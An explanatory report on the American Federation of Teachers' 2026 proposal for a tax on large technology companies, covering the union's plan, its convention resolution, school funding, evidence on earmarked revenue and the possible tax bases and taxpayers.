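# The American Federation of Teachers' 2026 proposal for a tax on large technology companies

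## The teachers' union and its May 2026 plan for schools and AI

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) is the second-largest teachers' union in the United States. On May 27, 2026, its president, Randi Weingarten, proposed a "tech tax" on the largest technology companies as the last item in a ten-point plan for schools in an age of artificial intelligence (AI). Weingarten argued that AI harms workers and families and that the companies profiting from it should pay for that harm. In July 2026, delegates to the union's convention voted for a broader version of the tax. Both versions are still political demands, without a rate or a draft bill.

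### The union and the speech

The AFT's members include classroom aides, university staff, government employees and nurses as well as teachers, which may be one reason the union's case for the tax ranges well beyond schools. The union usually gives its size as 1.8 million, but Weingarten's September 2026 letter to the Treasury secretary about the financial risks of the AI boom used the more exact figure of 1.875 million (AFT, 2026). Only the National Education Association (NEA), with 2.8 million members, is larger.

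Weingarten, a former civics teacher from Brooklyn, first won the union's presidency in July 2008. Delegates re-elected her to a tenth two-year term in July 2026, according to *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (Sparks, 2026). Only Albert Shanker, president from 1974 to 1997, has held the office longer.

She gave the May speech at the National Press Club in Washington and spent much of it on children and screens. Weingarten (2026), in *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on*, leaned on an analysis by the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath of fourth and eighth graders' scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a nationwide test. Scores had risen for years before schools took up digital devices on a large scale; afterwards they tended to fall, often sharply. Weingarten granted that correlation is not causation, and answered that Horvath cites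 research with the same pattern across states, countries and subjects. That makes coincidence less likely, but it does not separate the laptop on the school desk from the phone that the same children were getting at home. In any case she was not asking schools to give up the technology altogether. She asked for ten things:

1. No screens, online tests included, from prekindergarten through second grade, unless there is a compelling reason such as a pupil's special needs.
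2. No student-facing AI (tools that pupils use themselves, such as digital tutors and chatbots) in elementary schools, supervision by educators in later grades, and no "social companion" chatbots before at least age 16.
3. Active learning, through projects and career-related courses, as the norm in every grade, with new accountability systems to match.
4. A solid foundation in literacy, numeracy and civic engagement.
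5. Attention to well-being, so that pupils and their families have their basic needs met.
6. Protection for intellectual property and academic freedom, and support for teachers' own decisions about classroom technology.
7. A "gold standard" for AI safety and privacy, with no place in schools for companies that fall short of it.
8. An independent research consortium that takes no money from the industries it studies.
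9. Adequate funding of education by the states and the federal government.
10. The tech tax.

Several of these points predate the AI chatbots. Weingarten has been asking for more community schools, which bring health care and social services to the school site, since her first speech as president 18 years earlier. Sparks (2026), in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*, gave the tax its press name and described the AI demands as part of a larger, traditionally progressive plan. The tax fits a little oddly in that plan, since the other nine points concern pupils, teachers or research on education.

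In point 10, Weingarten proposed a "'tech tax' on Big Tech's earnings and on some business operations" so that the companies would pay a fair share for the technology's bad effects on American families. Her only example of these effects was workers losing their jobs to AI. She did not specify a rate, the size above which a company would owe the tax, an authority to collect it, or a start date. Later in the speech she said that the tax "could" fall on earnings, some business operations, hardware or data processing, which leaves the choice open. She kept the tax separate from school funding, which she covered in point 9, and did not mention schools in point 10.

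### The union's partnership with AI companies

Less than a year earlier, the union had partnered with three AI companies, at least one of which, Microsoft, fits any definition of Big Tech. In July 2025 the AFT and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers, announced the National Academy for AI Instruction, a Manhattan training center for teachers. Microsoft, OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) pledged $23 million over five years. Gecker (2025), in *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training*, reported that Microsoft would provide $12.5 million, OpenAI $8 million plus $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic $500,000. At the launch the AFT set a goal of training 400,000 educators in five years, about a tenth of the country's teachers, so the pledge comes to roughly $58 per educator.

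Weingarten told Gecker that the union had approached the companies because nobody else was helping. Under the terms, educators design and lead the training, the sessions include tools from several companies, and the union owns the material. Robin Lake, who directs the Center on Reinventing Public Education, pointed out that the funders have a stake in the outcome. Education Week (2025) quoted a more favorable view from Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center. She thought the academy money was more meaningful than a general pledge that companies were signing at the time, because it had a specific dollar amount.

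The union's executive council endorsed the academy on July 22, 2025, in *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*, which does not mention a tax. Council members worried about bias, privacy and job security, but they also thought AI might personalize teaching and cut paperwork.

Sparks treated the May plan as a sharp turn by a union that had wanted a "seat at the table" and now would bar much student use of AI in classrooms. Events in Newark partly support this reading. Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten backs crackdown on classroom technology* (2026) reports that the day before the speech, the Newark school district put out a press release about Weingarten's visit to see how elementary pupils were using an AI chatbot called Khanmigo. Point 2 of her plan would end that use. The AFT has become much stricter about children's use of AI, but it still wants teachers to learn the tools.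 It has kept the academy, and its convention promised in July 2026 to promote it.

The partnership has also produced results on point 7. In May Weingarten said that the three companies had agreed "in principle" to the union's safety standards. Microsoft then accepted a binding 30-page agreement on September 9. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the company may not train AI models on student data, apart from some safety-related data, and must report breaches within 72 hours. On November 9 the AFT (2026) announced a legally binding agreement with Anthropic as well. When the Microsoft agreement came out, the AFT listed New York City and Los Angeles among the school systems that had adopted a framework like its own for screens and AI, though Weingarten had said in the speech that Los Angeles changed course the month before it. The union could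 win a privacy standard by bargaining with companies and limits on screens by persuading school districts, but it needs a legislature to pass a tax.

### From a speech to union policy

The speech was a proposal from the union's leader, and so were the union's texts of the following month. On the day of the speech, the union's press office issued AFT's *‘Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On’*, which worded point 10 almost identically. On June 21 the AFT published a column in which Weingarten described a tax on Big Tech's earnings to "compensate the country" but did not mention business operations. AFT's *10 Point Plan* (2026), the campaign web page dated June 25, shortened point 10 to a tax that pays for the consequences of AI and again kept school funding as a separate point.

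Support for a tech tax became AFT policy on July 18, 2026, when delegates to the union's biennial convention adopted *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (the July resolution). More than 3,000 delegates attended. The resolution commits the union to support a "substantial" tech tax on a longer list of targets than Weingarten's and includes public education among the uses for the money, but it does not set a rate. AFT's *Resolutions adopted at Convention 2026* (2026) also includes a resolution on the "tax gap", the difference between the taxes that people and companies owe and what they pay.

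The vote gives the union's officers and lobbyists a mandate to campaign for the tax, whoever is union president. It does not oblige members of Congress or state legislators to act. Where the speech and the July resolution differ, the resolution is the better guide to what the AFT as an organization wants.

In *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, an essay dated December 1, Weingarten (2026) went further on AI itself, calling for an immediate pause on frontier (the most advanced) systems where they pose potentially catastrophic risks. She cited the May speech and summarized the union's work as limiting screens and AI, protecting children's data, and giving teachers training and a voice. She did not include the tax in that summary, perhaps only because the essay had another subject.

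### Some tax vocabulary

Anyone who wanted to turn the proposal into law would have to fill its gaps, and two basic terms help describe how. The tax base is what a government taxes, such as a company's profit, revenue, equipment or electricity use. The rate is the share of the base, or the amount per unit, that the taxpayer owes. Multiplying the base by the rate gives the tax revenue, at least until companies change their behavior to avoid the tax.

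A gross receipts tax applies to a company's revenue, so the company owes it whether or not it makes a profit. For a hypothetical company with $100 billion in sales and $20 billion in profit, a 3 percent gross receipts tax would come to $3 billion, the same as a 15 percent tax on profit. If higher costs eliminated the profit the next year but sales stayed the same, the company would owe nothing under the profit tax and still owe $3 billion under the gross receipts tax. Point 10 uses the word "earnings", which usually means profit in company accounts, but people also use it loosely.

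An excise tax is a tax on a particular product or activity, often a fixed amount per unit. A hypothetical tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that data centers use would raise $100 million if they used 10 billion kilowatt-hours. A tax on hardware or data processing, two of the possibilities that Weingarten mentioned, would probably be some kind of excise tax.

The incidence of a tax is who ends up bearing it. The company that sends the money to the government can raise its prices, hold down wages or accept lower profits. A tax aimed at the shareholders of a software company could therefore fall in part on a school district that pays more for its software.

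An earmark is a legal rule that money from a given tax must go to a given purpose. The May plan has no earmark. The July resolution lists the uses the union would like, but these would become an earmark only if a legislature wrote them into law. Even then, legislators can cut the other money they give to the same purpose, unless the law forbids it.

### How American public schools get their money

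Public schools in the United States get money from federal, state and local governments, with the federal government contributing the least. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Public School Spending Per Pupil Reaches Historic High in 2024* (2026) reports that the schools' revenue was $994.9 billion in fiscal year 2024. OPB's *Inflation is sucking the life out of teacher pay raises, report says* (2026) cites newer estimates from the NEA.

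| Source of revenue | Fiscal 2024 (U.S. Census Bureau) | 2025 (NEA estimates, from OPB) |
|---|---|---|
| State governments | 45.2% ($450.0 billion) | 47% |
| Local sources | 43.2% ($429.8 billion) | about 45% |
| Federal government | 11.6% ($115.1 billion) | 7.8% |

The NEA puts the federal share for 2026 lower still, at 7.3 percent. The decline is partly due to earlier federal funding winding down, and the two bodies may also count differently. Lieberman (2026), in *From the Feds on Down, School Funding Is Uncertain*, used a round figure of $1 in every $10, which has held for much of this century, and added that even that funding has recently been tumultuous for many district leaders. Federal money goes largely to schools with poor pupils and to special education, so some states depend on it far more than others. In fiscal 2024 it made up 22.7 percent of school revenue in Mississippi and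 6.3 percent in New Jersey.

Property taxes supply 63.3 percent of local school funding, which gives districts with valuable property an advantage. States distribute their own share by formula, partly to reduce that advantage, though the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *How is K-12 education funded* notes that disparities remain. Spending per pupil ranged from $11,060 in Idaho to $31,918 in New York. Under point 9, Weingarten mainly criticized the states, saying that 42 of them devote a smaller share of their economies to public schools than they did in 2006.

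To get money from a tech tax to classrooms, Congress would have to use federal school funding, which is the smallest of these three channels and has lately been unsteady, or create a new channel. A state could put revenue from its own tech tax into its school funding formula, but pupils in other states would get nothing. Increasing public schools' fiscal 2024 revenue by one percent would cost about $10 billion a year.

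## What the tax would pay for

In the May plan, Weingarten proposed the tech tax only as payment for the harm that AI does, so the money might never go to schools. She separately wanted better school funding and independent research on technology in education, but accounts of the plan tend not to distinguish these three goals.

### Compensation, schools and research in the May speech

After reading out her ten points, Weingarten asked who would pay for the disruption that AI causes. She named those who might otherwise have to: workers losing their jobs (16,000 a month, by an estimate she gave without a source), retirees with rising energy bills, and taxpayers keeping other people out of destitution. She also named environmental costs such as toxic waste and water shortages. Her answer was the tech tax, which she described near the end of the speech as a way "to compensate the country for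 the consequences". In her July convention keynote, *Building Our Power to Create a Better Future*, Weingarten (2026) said the tax should hold technology companies accountable for the disruption their products create, and again did not connect it with schools.

"Compensate" is ambiguous here. The harm could be only the reason for taxing the companies, with the money going into the Treasury like that from any other tax, or the government could pay the money to the people who were harmed. A worker who has lost a job to AI is certain to get something only in the second case, and Weingarten did not propose a fund, a benefit or a test of who would qualify. Sparks, covering the speech for Education Week, took her to mean spending, and reported that the money would go toward mitigating AI-related job disruption. That is a fair inference from point 10, where displaced workers are the only example,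 but it is narrower than the speech as a whole, which also covered energy bills and water shortages.

Point 9 covers school funding. Weingarten asked the states and the federal government to reverse the disinvestment that followed the Great Recession and to direct money to the pupils who need it most. She did not want AI and vouchers (public money for private school tuition) to take still more funding from public schools. When she returned to school funding later in the speech, she talked about state budgets, vouchers and a federal tax credit for private schooling, not the tech tax.

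Point 8 calls for an independent research consortium to find out which teaching practices work and how AI and screens affect pupils. Weingarten thought it senseless for 50 states and 13,000 school districts each to study the best reading strategies or the right amount of screen time. She suggested that the consortium could be a new body funded by pooled public and philanthropic money, or that the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, could take on the work and contract it to outside researchers. She presented the consortium separately from the tax, and so did Chalkbeat's report.

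Other accounts misstated what the tax would pay for. Particle.news' *AFT President Unveils 10-Point Plan to Limit Screens and Student-Facing AI*, an aggregator's summary, described a tax on technology companies "to fund independent research". The blog Big Education Ape (2026) said the tax would fund public education as well as offset economic disruption. The speech gave no basis for saying that the tax would fund research or public education. The mistake is easy to make because the plan has several expensive items and only one new source of money. Sparks, for example, reported that the plan also called for the federal government to develop AI safety research and teacher training independently of AI developers. A reader could well assume that the tax would pay for both, but Weingarten did not assign it to either. The blog's claim about schools was wrong when it appeared, but seven weeks later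 the union adopted something close to it.

### The uses listed in the July resolution

Sparks described the July vote as codifying the May plan. On the use of the money, though, the delegates went well beyond it. In the resolution, the AFT holds that revenue from the tax "should be directed toward" eight things:

- public education
- workforce retraining and transition programs
- pension protections
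- health care
- affordable housing
- climate mitigation
- modern infrastructure
- support for workers and communities disrupted by technological change

The proposed uses do not include research. Public education is listed first, but the wording does not give it priority over housing or pensions. Retraining and support for disrupted workers are compensation in the sense of the May speech, and climate mitigation arguably is too, given what Weingarten said about the environment. Pensions, health care and housing would need money even if AI did not exist, and a union of teachers, nurses and public employees can be expected to ask for them in any year.

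The delegates' second justification allows for these wider uses. According to the resolution's preamble, taxpayer-funded research and publicly educated workers were central to building the technology, so the public deserves a share of the gains. This argument would support spending the money on schools even if AI had harmed no pupils, whereas the argument about harm supports it only to the extent that AI has harmed schools.

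The union has listed eight uses for the money but has not proposed how to divide it, so the list is still a long way from an earmark. Michigan, by contrast, divides its recreational marijuana tax revenue in fixed shares. According to *Recreational Marijuana Revenue Allocation by State*, a comparison of state laws, 35 percent goes to the School Aid Fund, 35 percent to transportation, 15 percent to municipalities and 15 percent to counties. Michigan legislators would have to change that rule to give schools a smaller share, while a legislature following the AFT's list could give schools 90 percent of the money or 1 percent. As an illustration, if a legislature divided the money equally among the eight uses, the tax would have to raise about $80 billion a year to increase public schools' revenue by one percent.

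Delegates had a chance to specify each use's share of the revenue. The union's Labor and the Economy Committee handled the resolution, and AFT's *2026 Committee Reports, Volume One* (2026) contains the draft that went to the convention. The adopted text adds a clause on workers' right to refuse unsafe AI systems, but its list of uses is identical to the draft's.

The resolution includes general guidance on how schools should spend public money. It puts smaller classes, mental health support, libraries, the arts, career education and community schools ahead of "unproven or harmful AI technologies". If a legislature applied this guidance to the tech tax, schools could not spend the revenue on more software from the technology companies, or at least not until they had funded those other priorities.

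### Research and the ban on industry money

If Congress used the tax to pay for the research consortium, as Particle.news described, it would break a literal reading of point 8, under which the research "should not be paid for by the industries whose products are being researched", because the money would come from Big Tech. The July resolution is, if anything, stricter. It calls for the consortium to be free from "corporate influence or industry funding", which makes industry funding objectionable even without influence.

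The literal reading is too broad, however. Technology companies already pay corporate income tax, which goes into the same Treasury as everyone else's taxes and helps pay for the Institute of Education Sciences, which Weingarten suggested as a home for the research. If a company's taxes counted as industry funding, almost any federal study of an industry would count as funded by that industry.

The rule makes more sense if its purpose is to limit companies' control over research. A company that gives a grant can choose who receives it, set conditions, and decline to renew it if it dislikes the findings. It has none of these powers over a tax, because it pays the same amount whatever the researchers find and Congress decides where the money goes. A tech tax that Congress collected and spent through its ordinary budget would therefore be compatible with point 8.

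An earmark for the consortium would be more awkward. If the law gave it a fixed share of the tech tax, its budget would rise and fall with the industry's success, so the researchers would have a stake in the products they were studying. Any company that lobbied to repeal the tax would also be lobbying to defund the research. Congress could avoid most of this by giving the consortium a set amount from general revenue. The philanthropic money that Weingarten was willing to accept may be the larger gap in her rule, because a foundation built on a technology fortune is not a technology company but can still pick the projects it likes.

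The AI companies voluntarily fund the union's own training academy. Weingarten said in May that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum, as Sparks reported. That is somewhat reassuring, but a tax would make such promises unnecessary. The July resolution also recommends the academy as a source of "research and best practices" as well as training, so the delegates accepted some industry-funded research in the same document in which they ruled it out for the consortium. There may be a defensible line between helping teachers use AI and judging whether AI is good for pupils, but the AFT has not drawn it.

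A compulsory tax would not protect researchers from the government. Weingarten wanted the consortium to be independent of both politics and industry, and she complained that the Trump administration had refused to distribute $289 million that Congress had appropriated for education research. An administration could withhold the revenue from a tech tax in the same way.

### Whether earmarked money adds to school budgets

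Even if the law reserves a fixed share of the revenue for schools, they might not end up with more money. For example, a state might spend $10 billion a year on schools from its general fund, then raise $500 million from a new tax earmarked for them. The legislature could put the whole $500 million into schools, as the law requires, and cut the general fund's contribution to $9.5 billion. Schools would still have $10 billion, and the legislature would have $500 million for roads or tax cuts. Economists call money fungible when one dollar can replace another in this way.

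*Does Earmarking Matter?* (Novarro, 2002) explains why an earmark seldom stops a legislature from using new revenue to replace existing school funding. States generally spend far more on education than the earmarked tax brings in, so the legislature can put all of that revenue toward schools without changing how much it planned to spend on them. By that reasoning, an earmark should have no effect on total school spending.

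An earmark could still affect school spending through voters. *The Impact of Lotteries on State Education Expenditures* (Pantuosco, Seyfried and Stonebraker, 2007) models legislators who divide a budget to win the most support. They set spending so that an extra dollar for schools would gain them as much support as an extra dollar for highways or welfare. New revenue enlarges the budget by the same amount whether or not it is earmarked, so the earmark matters only if it changes what voters reward. Voters who were promised money for schools may punish legislators who fail to deliver it, in which case the earmark raises school spending. But voters may also assume that the earmark meets the schools' needs and stop asking for more, which would let legislators spend less on schools than they would have without it.

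Most of the evidence on earmarking comes from state lotteries, because many states introduced them with a promise to spend the profits on education. *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (Evans and Zhang, 2007) followed lottery states over a number of years. At the time, 38 states had lotteries and 16 of them earmarked the profits for primary and secondary schools. Local school districts received 50 to 70 cents of each earmarked dollar, compared with about 30 cents of each dollar that went into a state's general fund. Districts spent at least 80 percent of the money they received on schools, so at least 40 to 56 cents of each earmarked dollar reached the schools. Earmarking helped, but a large part of the money went elsewhere. Novarro also found that an earmarked dollar added about 36 cents more to education spending than a dollar without an earmark.

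Jones (2013), in *Education's gambling problem*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion using budget data for all 50 states from 1989 to 2008. Twelve states introduced an education lottery or converted an existing lottery into one during that period. Jones compared the change in those states with the change in the others over the same years, a method known as difference-in-differences, so that nationwide trends cancel out. After an education lottery began, state revenue rose by about 3 percent and spending on everything except education rose by nearly 6 percent, but education spending did not rise measurably.

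Jones estimates that education spending fell by about 1 percent, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a rise of 5 percent, so some of the lottery money may have reached education undetected. The clearest increases outside education were in financial administration and in payments such as unemployment and retirement benefits, which are not obvious places for a legislature to shift money taken from schools. Jones also studied a later period than Evans and Zhang and counted all education spending, including universities. When Jones looked only at primary and secondary schools in the earlier years that Evans and Zhang had studied, Jones too found a positive effect.

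Private donations to education-related organizations also fell, by roughly 8 percent after an education lottery began, according to Jones's study of nonprofit groups' tax returns. The groups were not doing less fundraising, so donors more likely gave less because they believed the state had stepped in. But most donations to education go to colleges and universities, so public schools would have lost less than the percentage suggests.

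Other studies point to a good deal of substitution. Pantuosco and colleagues compared twelve states in five regional groups, each containing at least one state that earmarked lottery profits for schools and one that did not. They found little or no effect on school funding in the states with an earmark and an increase in those without, though twelve states is a small sample for such a surprising result. The economists George Crowley and Adam Hoffer studied earmarks more generally for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University. They found that earmarking raises total spending on the chosen purpose only a little but raises spending on other things a lot.

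Even when the total rises, some intended beneficiaries can lose. *Supplement or Supplant?* (Bell, Wehde and Stucky, 2020) studied lottery earmarks for higher education, using data on all 50 states from 1990 to 2009. According to Brookings' summary of the results, *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue*, appropriations for higher education rose by about 5 percent, starting in the second year, and merit scholarships grew, but states cut need-based aid by about 12 percent.

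For a state tech tax earmarked for schools, Evans and Zhang's estimates are probably the best guide, since they concern primary and secondary schools and compare earmarked with ordinary revenue. They would justify planning on about half of each earmarked dollar adding to school spending. The comparison is loose because the estimates come from lotteries. People choose to buy lottery tickets, and states advertise where the profits go, whereas large companies would be required to pay the tax.

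### How federal money could reach a school district

Money from a federal tech tax would take a longer route to schools because Congress would have to appropriate it, most simply through an existing program. The obvious candidate is Title I, the main federal program for schools with many low-income pupils. Weingarten counted support for such pupils among the federal government's core responsibilities. The Department of Education divides Title I money by formulas that depend largely on the number of children from poor families. State education agencies pass the money to districts, which direct it to their poorer schools.

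Congress could distribute the money through an existing formula, but the formula would allocate it by poverty rather than by the harm AI had done. A suburb where many programmers had lost their jobs would receive little extra unless their families became poor enough to count in the formula, and the increase would not come until the government's data reflected the change. A poor rural district would receive more immediately, even if AI had displaced nobody there. This fits Weingarten's point 9 better than her point 10.

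Title I has one advantage over a lottery earmark, which is that districts must use the federal money to supplement state and local funds, not replace them. Brookings notes that lottery earmarks for higher education have few, if any, safeguards of this kind. But the rule does not bind Congress. If the tech tax put $5 billion into Title I, Congress could cut the program's ordinary appropriation by the same amount in the same budget, and districts would be no better off. The law creating the tax could set a minimum for the ordinary appropriation, though a later Congress could repeal that minimum.

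## Which companies would pay, and on what

The AFT has not listed the companies that would owe the tech tax or decided what to tax. The two choices depend on each other. Apple would owe a tax on profit, but OpenAI and Anthropic would not, because they are not profitable. Taxing the use of AI models instead would reach those two companies but very little of Apple's business.

### The meaning of "Big Tech"

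Weingarten used the phrase "Big Tech" several times in the May speech without defining it. She also spoke of "tech titans" and "tech kingpins", but did not name any company that would have to pay. Sparks, reporting on the speech that day, could not tell whether the tax would apply only to companies that develop AI tools.

Big Tech usually means the largest technology companies: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and, more recently, Nvidia. If Weingarten meant those, Apple would pay even if it had no AI products, and people could argue over whether OpenAI and Anthropic belong. She may instead have meant the companies behind AI, whatever their size. Her reason for the tax suggests this, since she wanted payment for the consequences of AI. In the same speech, she blamed phones and social media for a lot of harm but did not give that harm as a reason for the tax.

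In August 2026, the AFT endorsed a House bill that would tax large AI companies on their AI sales, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This is the closest the union has come to defining which companies would pay, though endorsing the bill does not commit it to the bill's definition.

### The four targets in the July resolution

Delegates widened the proposed tax in July but did not make it much more specific. The AFT resolution names four targets without defining them: major technology corporations, profits from AI, large-scale automation systems, and the operation of data centers.

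These four targets are different kinds of things: a technology corporation is a possible taxpayer, profit is something to tax, an automation system is equipment or software, and running a data center is a line of business. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the tax base from the taxpayer, who is legally liable, and from the remitter, who sends the money to the government. In a sales tax, the customer is the taxpayer and the shop is the remitter. A law would have to specify all three for each target. "Major technology corporations" identifies only the taxpayer. "AI-driven profits" identifies only the tax base, and a bank that made money by trading with AI would have such profits too.

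The targets also overlap. Microsoft, for example, is a major technology corporation that runs data centers and sells AI, so it could owe tax several times on the same activity. The resolution's next clause refers to "such taxes", so the delegates may have had several taxes in mind.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, sorts the options into six groups by what they tax and who would pay. Ten of the 34 are data-center taxes, which would fall on data-center operators, owners and investors, and on cloud providers. The paper's closest match for a tax on AI-driven profits is a windfall profits tax, one of ten taxes on AI companies and their products. "Major technology corporations" has no exact counterpart in the paper because the phrase describes a kind of company without specifying what to tax.

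The July resolution differs most from the May speech on the four taxes that employers would pay, one of which is on automation systems. A warehouse company that replaced its packers with robots could owe the tech tax even if it sold no technology.

Such a tax would also be hard to calculate. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, think the warehouse would be a fairly easy case, as would a call center that replaced its staff with chatbots. But a law firm that adopts AI may simply hire fewer junior lawyers, with no layoffs to count. Lawmakers would have to separate jobs lost to automation from jobs lost to a recession, a merger or outsourcing. A company that had used machines from the start would have replaced nobody, so it might escape a tax that an older competitor had to pay. Taxing the machines would avoid these problems, but lawmakers would then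 have to decide "what counts as one robot," a question the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin raised in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

### Earnings

Earnings is the most familiar of the four tax bases Weingarten mentioned in May, and Chalkbeat described the tech tax as a tax on earnings alone. If "earnings" is read strictly, the base would be a corporation's net profit for the year, which is its revenue minus the expenses the law lets it deduct. The corporation would owe a percentage of that profit and could report it with the corporate income tax return it already files.

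Ramzanali's catalog lists this as a corporate income tax increase, which would apply to businesses in general. To limit it to Big Tech, Congress would have to add a surcharge for technology companies or pass a windfall profits tax, which applies only to profit above the level the law defines as normal.

Congress would also have to decide which measure of profit to tax, because the profit a company reports to shareholders can be far higher than its taxable income. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and puts Microsoft's effective tax rate at 2.4 percent, compared with the statutory 21 percent. A surcharge on taxable income would leave those breaks in place.

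One of the breaks lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year it buys it. With this break, a hypothetical company that makes $100 billion in profit before equipment costs and buys $60 billion of servers would have $40 billion of taxable profit that year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would have $88 billion. The total deduction is the same either way, but a company that buys more servers every year can keep postponing much of its tax.

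The main way to avoid a tax on earnings is to move the profit abroad. A company can transfer the rights to its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pay the subsidiary to use them, which shifts profit out of the United States. Wamhoff and colleagues write that technology companies have long been particularly aggressive about this, and they expect AI companies to do the same. Congress could tax offshore profits that foreign governments have taxed too lightly.

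### Business operations

"Some business operations" is the vaguest of the four, since nearly everything a company does is a business operation. The July resolution suggests that the union mainly has data centers in mind, though selling AI services would also fit. The simplest tax base for either is gross receipts, meaning everything customers paid the company for that operation during the year, with no deduction for costs. Ramzanali lists a data center gross receipts tax and an AI revenue tax as separate options.

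The company that must file is easy to identify when one company sells AI services to another. It is harder to identify for data centers, because one company may own the building, another may run it, and a third may rent all the servers. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would make the operator liable, meaning the company that runs and maintains the center and can sell its services. The operator is often also the owner.

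A company that runs its own chatbot in its own data center does not bill itself, so the data center has no receipts from that work and would owe no gross receipts tax on it. The Senate staff would therefore assign the largest operators a "deemed minimum" of receipts, calculated from costs. It would include part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, the year's spending on items such as rent, wages and electricity, and a profit markup. The operator would owe tax on this minimum or its actual receipts, whichever was higher.

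In a hypothetical case, the year's share of a data center's building and equipment costs is $2 billion, and its running costs are $1 billion. With a markup of 20 percent, its deemed minimum would be $3.6 billion. If outside customers had paid it only $1 billion, a 3 percent tax would be $108 million, instead of the $30 million due on actual sales alone.

A tax on AI revenue has a similar weakness. If a company includes an AI assistant in an office software subscription without charging separately for it, someone has to decide how much of the subscription price counts as AI revenue. The company would benefit from naming a low figure.

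### Hardware

A hardware tax could apply to the purchase price of AI chips and servers, to their value each year, or to imports. A purchase tax is the easiest to measure because the price is on the invoice. The buyer would normally owe it, and the seller would collect it and file the return, as with a sales tax. For imported chips, the importer would file with customs. Ramzanali's catalog covers these options with a data center sales and use tax, a computer equipment tax, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips.

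In that catalog, chip taxes fall on data center operators and on chip importers and exporters. Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, would therefore collect a purchase tax from its customers but legally owe it only on equipment for its own use.

Many governments currently give tax breaks for this equipment. According to Ramzanali, sales and use tax exemptions and property tax reductions help finance the AI boom. A state could therefore tax hardware without creating a new tax, by ending its sales and use tax exemption for data centers.

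A company could avoid the tax by moving its computing elsewhere. An AI developer in California, for example, can rent computing power from a data center in another country without buying any chips in the United States. Faivre and Cen warn that data-center taxes in general encourage companies to move computation to lower-tax states or countries. Congress could prevent moves between states with a federal tax, but it would need a separate charge on rented computing to cover servers abroad.

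A fixed tax per chip would favor buyers of fewer, more powerful chips, whereas a tax set as a percentage of the price would not. Either version would need a definition of an AI chip that deals with graphics processors, which can run both video games and language models.

### Data processing

Data processing, taken literally, covers far more than AI. A bank posting payments and a school district running its payroll both process data. A tax aimed at AI would need a narrower measure, and lawmakers and researchers have mostly considered tokens, computing time and electricity.

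A token tax is an excise tax on the tokens that a language model processes. Tokens are the small units, often words or parts of words, into which the model divides text. The company selling access to the model would file the tax return. The tax might be fairly easy to collect, since AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. But Wamhoff and colleagues point out that each company defines its own tokens. The same prompt can produce different counts in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and a company can change its counting method.

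The bill that the AFT supports would tax the value of a company's tokens or its revenue from AI, whichever is higher. Casar said in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog that this was to stop companies from gaming the tax by redefining the token. For example, if a company doubled the length of its average token from four characters to eight, it would halve its token count for the same text, and a tax of a fixed amount per million tokens would also fall by half. A tax on a percentage of what customers paid would not change if the company charged the same for the same text.

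A tax on tokens sold also would not cover some AI. Faivre and Cen note that it would not apply to training new models, and that it could encourage companies to build AI for their own use instead of buying it. Nobody bills for tokens when a model runs on the customer's own phone, so a company could also lower its tax by moving work from its servers to the devices it sells.

A tax on computing time would cover training. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian group that opposes the idea, describes a "compute tax" in *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* as a charge on every unit of the computation and data processing behind AI and robotics. If the tax applied only to purchased computing power, the largest companies could avoid it by building their own data centers. Faivre and Cen would prevent this by taxing internal use as well. Internal use has no price, so the tax would have to be a fixed amount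 per unit, such as an hour of server time.

Electricity is the easiest of the three to measure, because utilities already meter it. The data center operator would probably file the tax return. Some data centers generate their own power on site, which utilities do not meter, so the law would have to require meters there too. Meters also do not record what the servers were doing, so a tax limited to AI would need a way to separate the electricity used by a chatbot from that used by email or streaming video in the same building.

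Ramzanali classifies the token tax as a tax on AI companies and products, and the electricity tax and a cloud computing tax as taxes on data centers. A tax on "data processing" could therefore fall on OpenAI or on the company whose servers OpenAI rents.

### Six test cases

The table applies one version of each tax base to six organizations. Earnings means all the profit of large technology companies, from AI or anything else. Business operations means gross receipts from AI services and data centers. Buyers of AI chips and servers owe the hardware tax. The data-processing tax is a tax on tokens, and the company that operates the model owes it even if it rents the servers. Only the earnings tax has a minimum company size or an exemption for nonprofits.

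| Organization | Profit or loss | Earnings | Business operations | Hardware | Data processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Profit | Pays | Pays only on AI or cloud services it sells, not on chips | Collects from buyers; pays on its own equipment | Pays only on models it operates |
| Microsoft | Profit | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| OpenAI or Anthropic | Loss | Pays nothing | Pays | Pays on servers it buys, not on those it rents | Pays |
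| Apple | Profit | Pays | Pays on AI and cloud services, not on phones | Pays on servers it buys | Pays on models it runs on servers; models on phones escape |
| Nonprofit school-chatbot provider | Usually no taxable profit | Pays nothing | Pays on what schools pay for the chatbot | Pays nothing if it rents computing power | Its model supplier pays |
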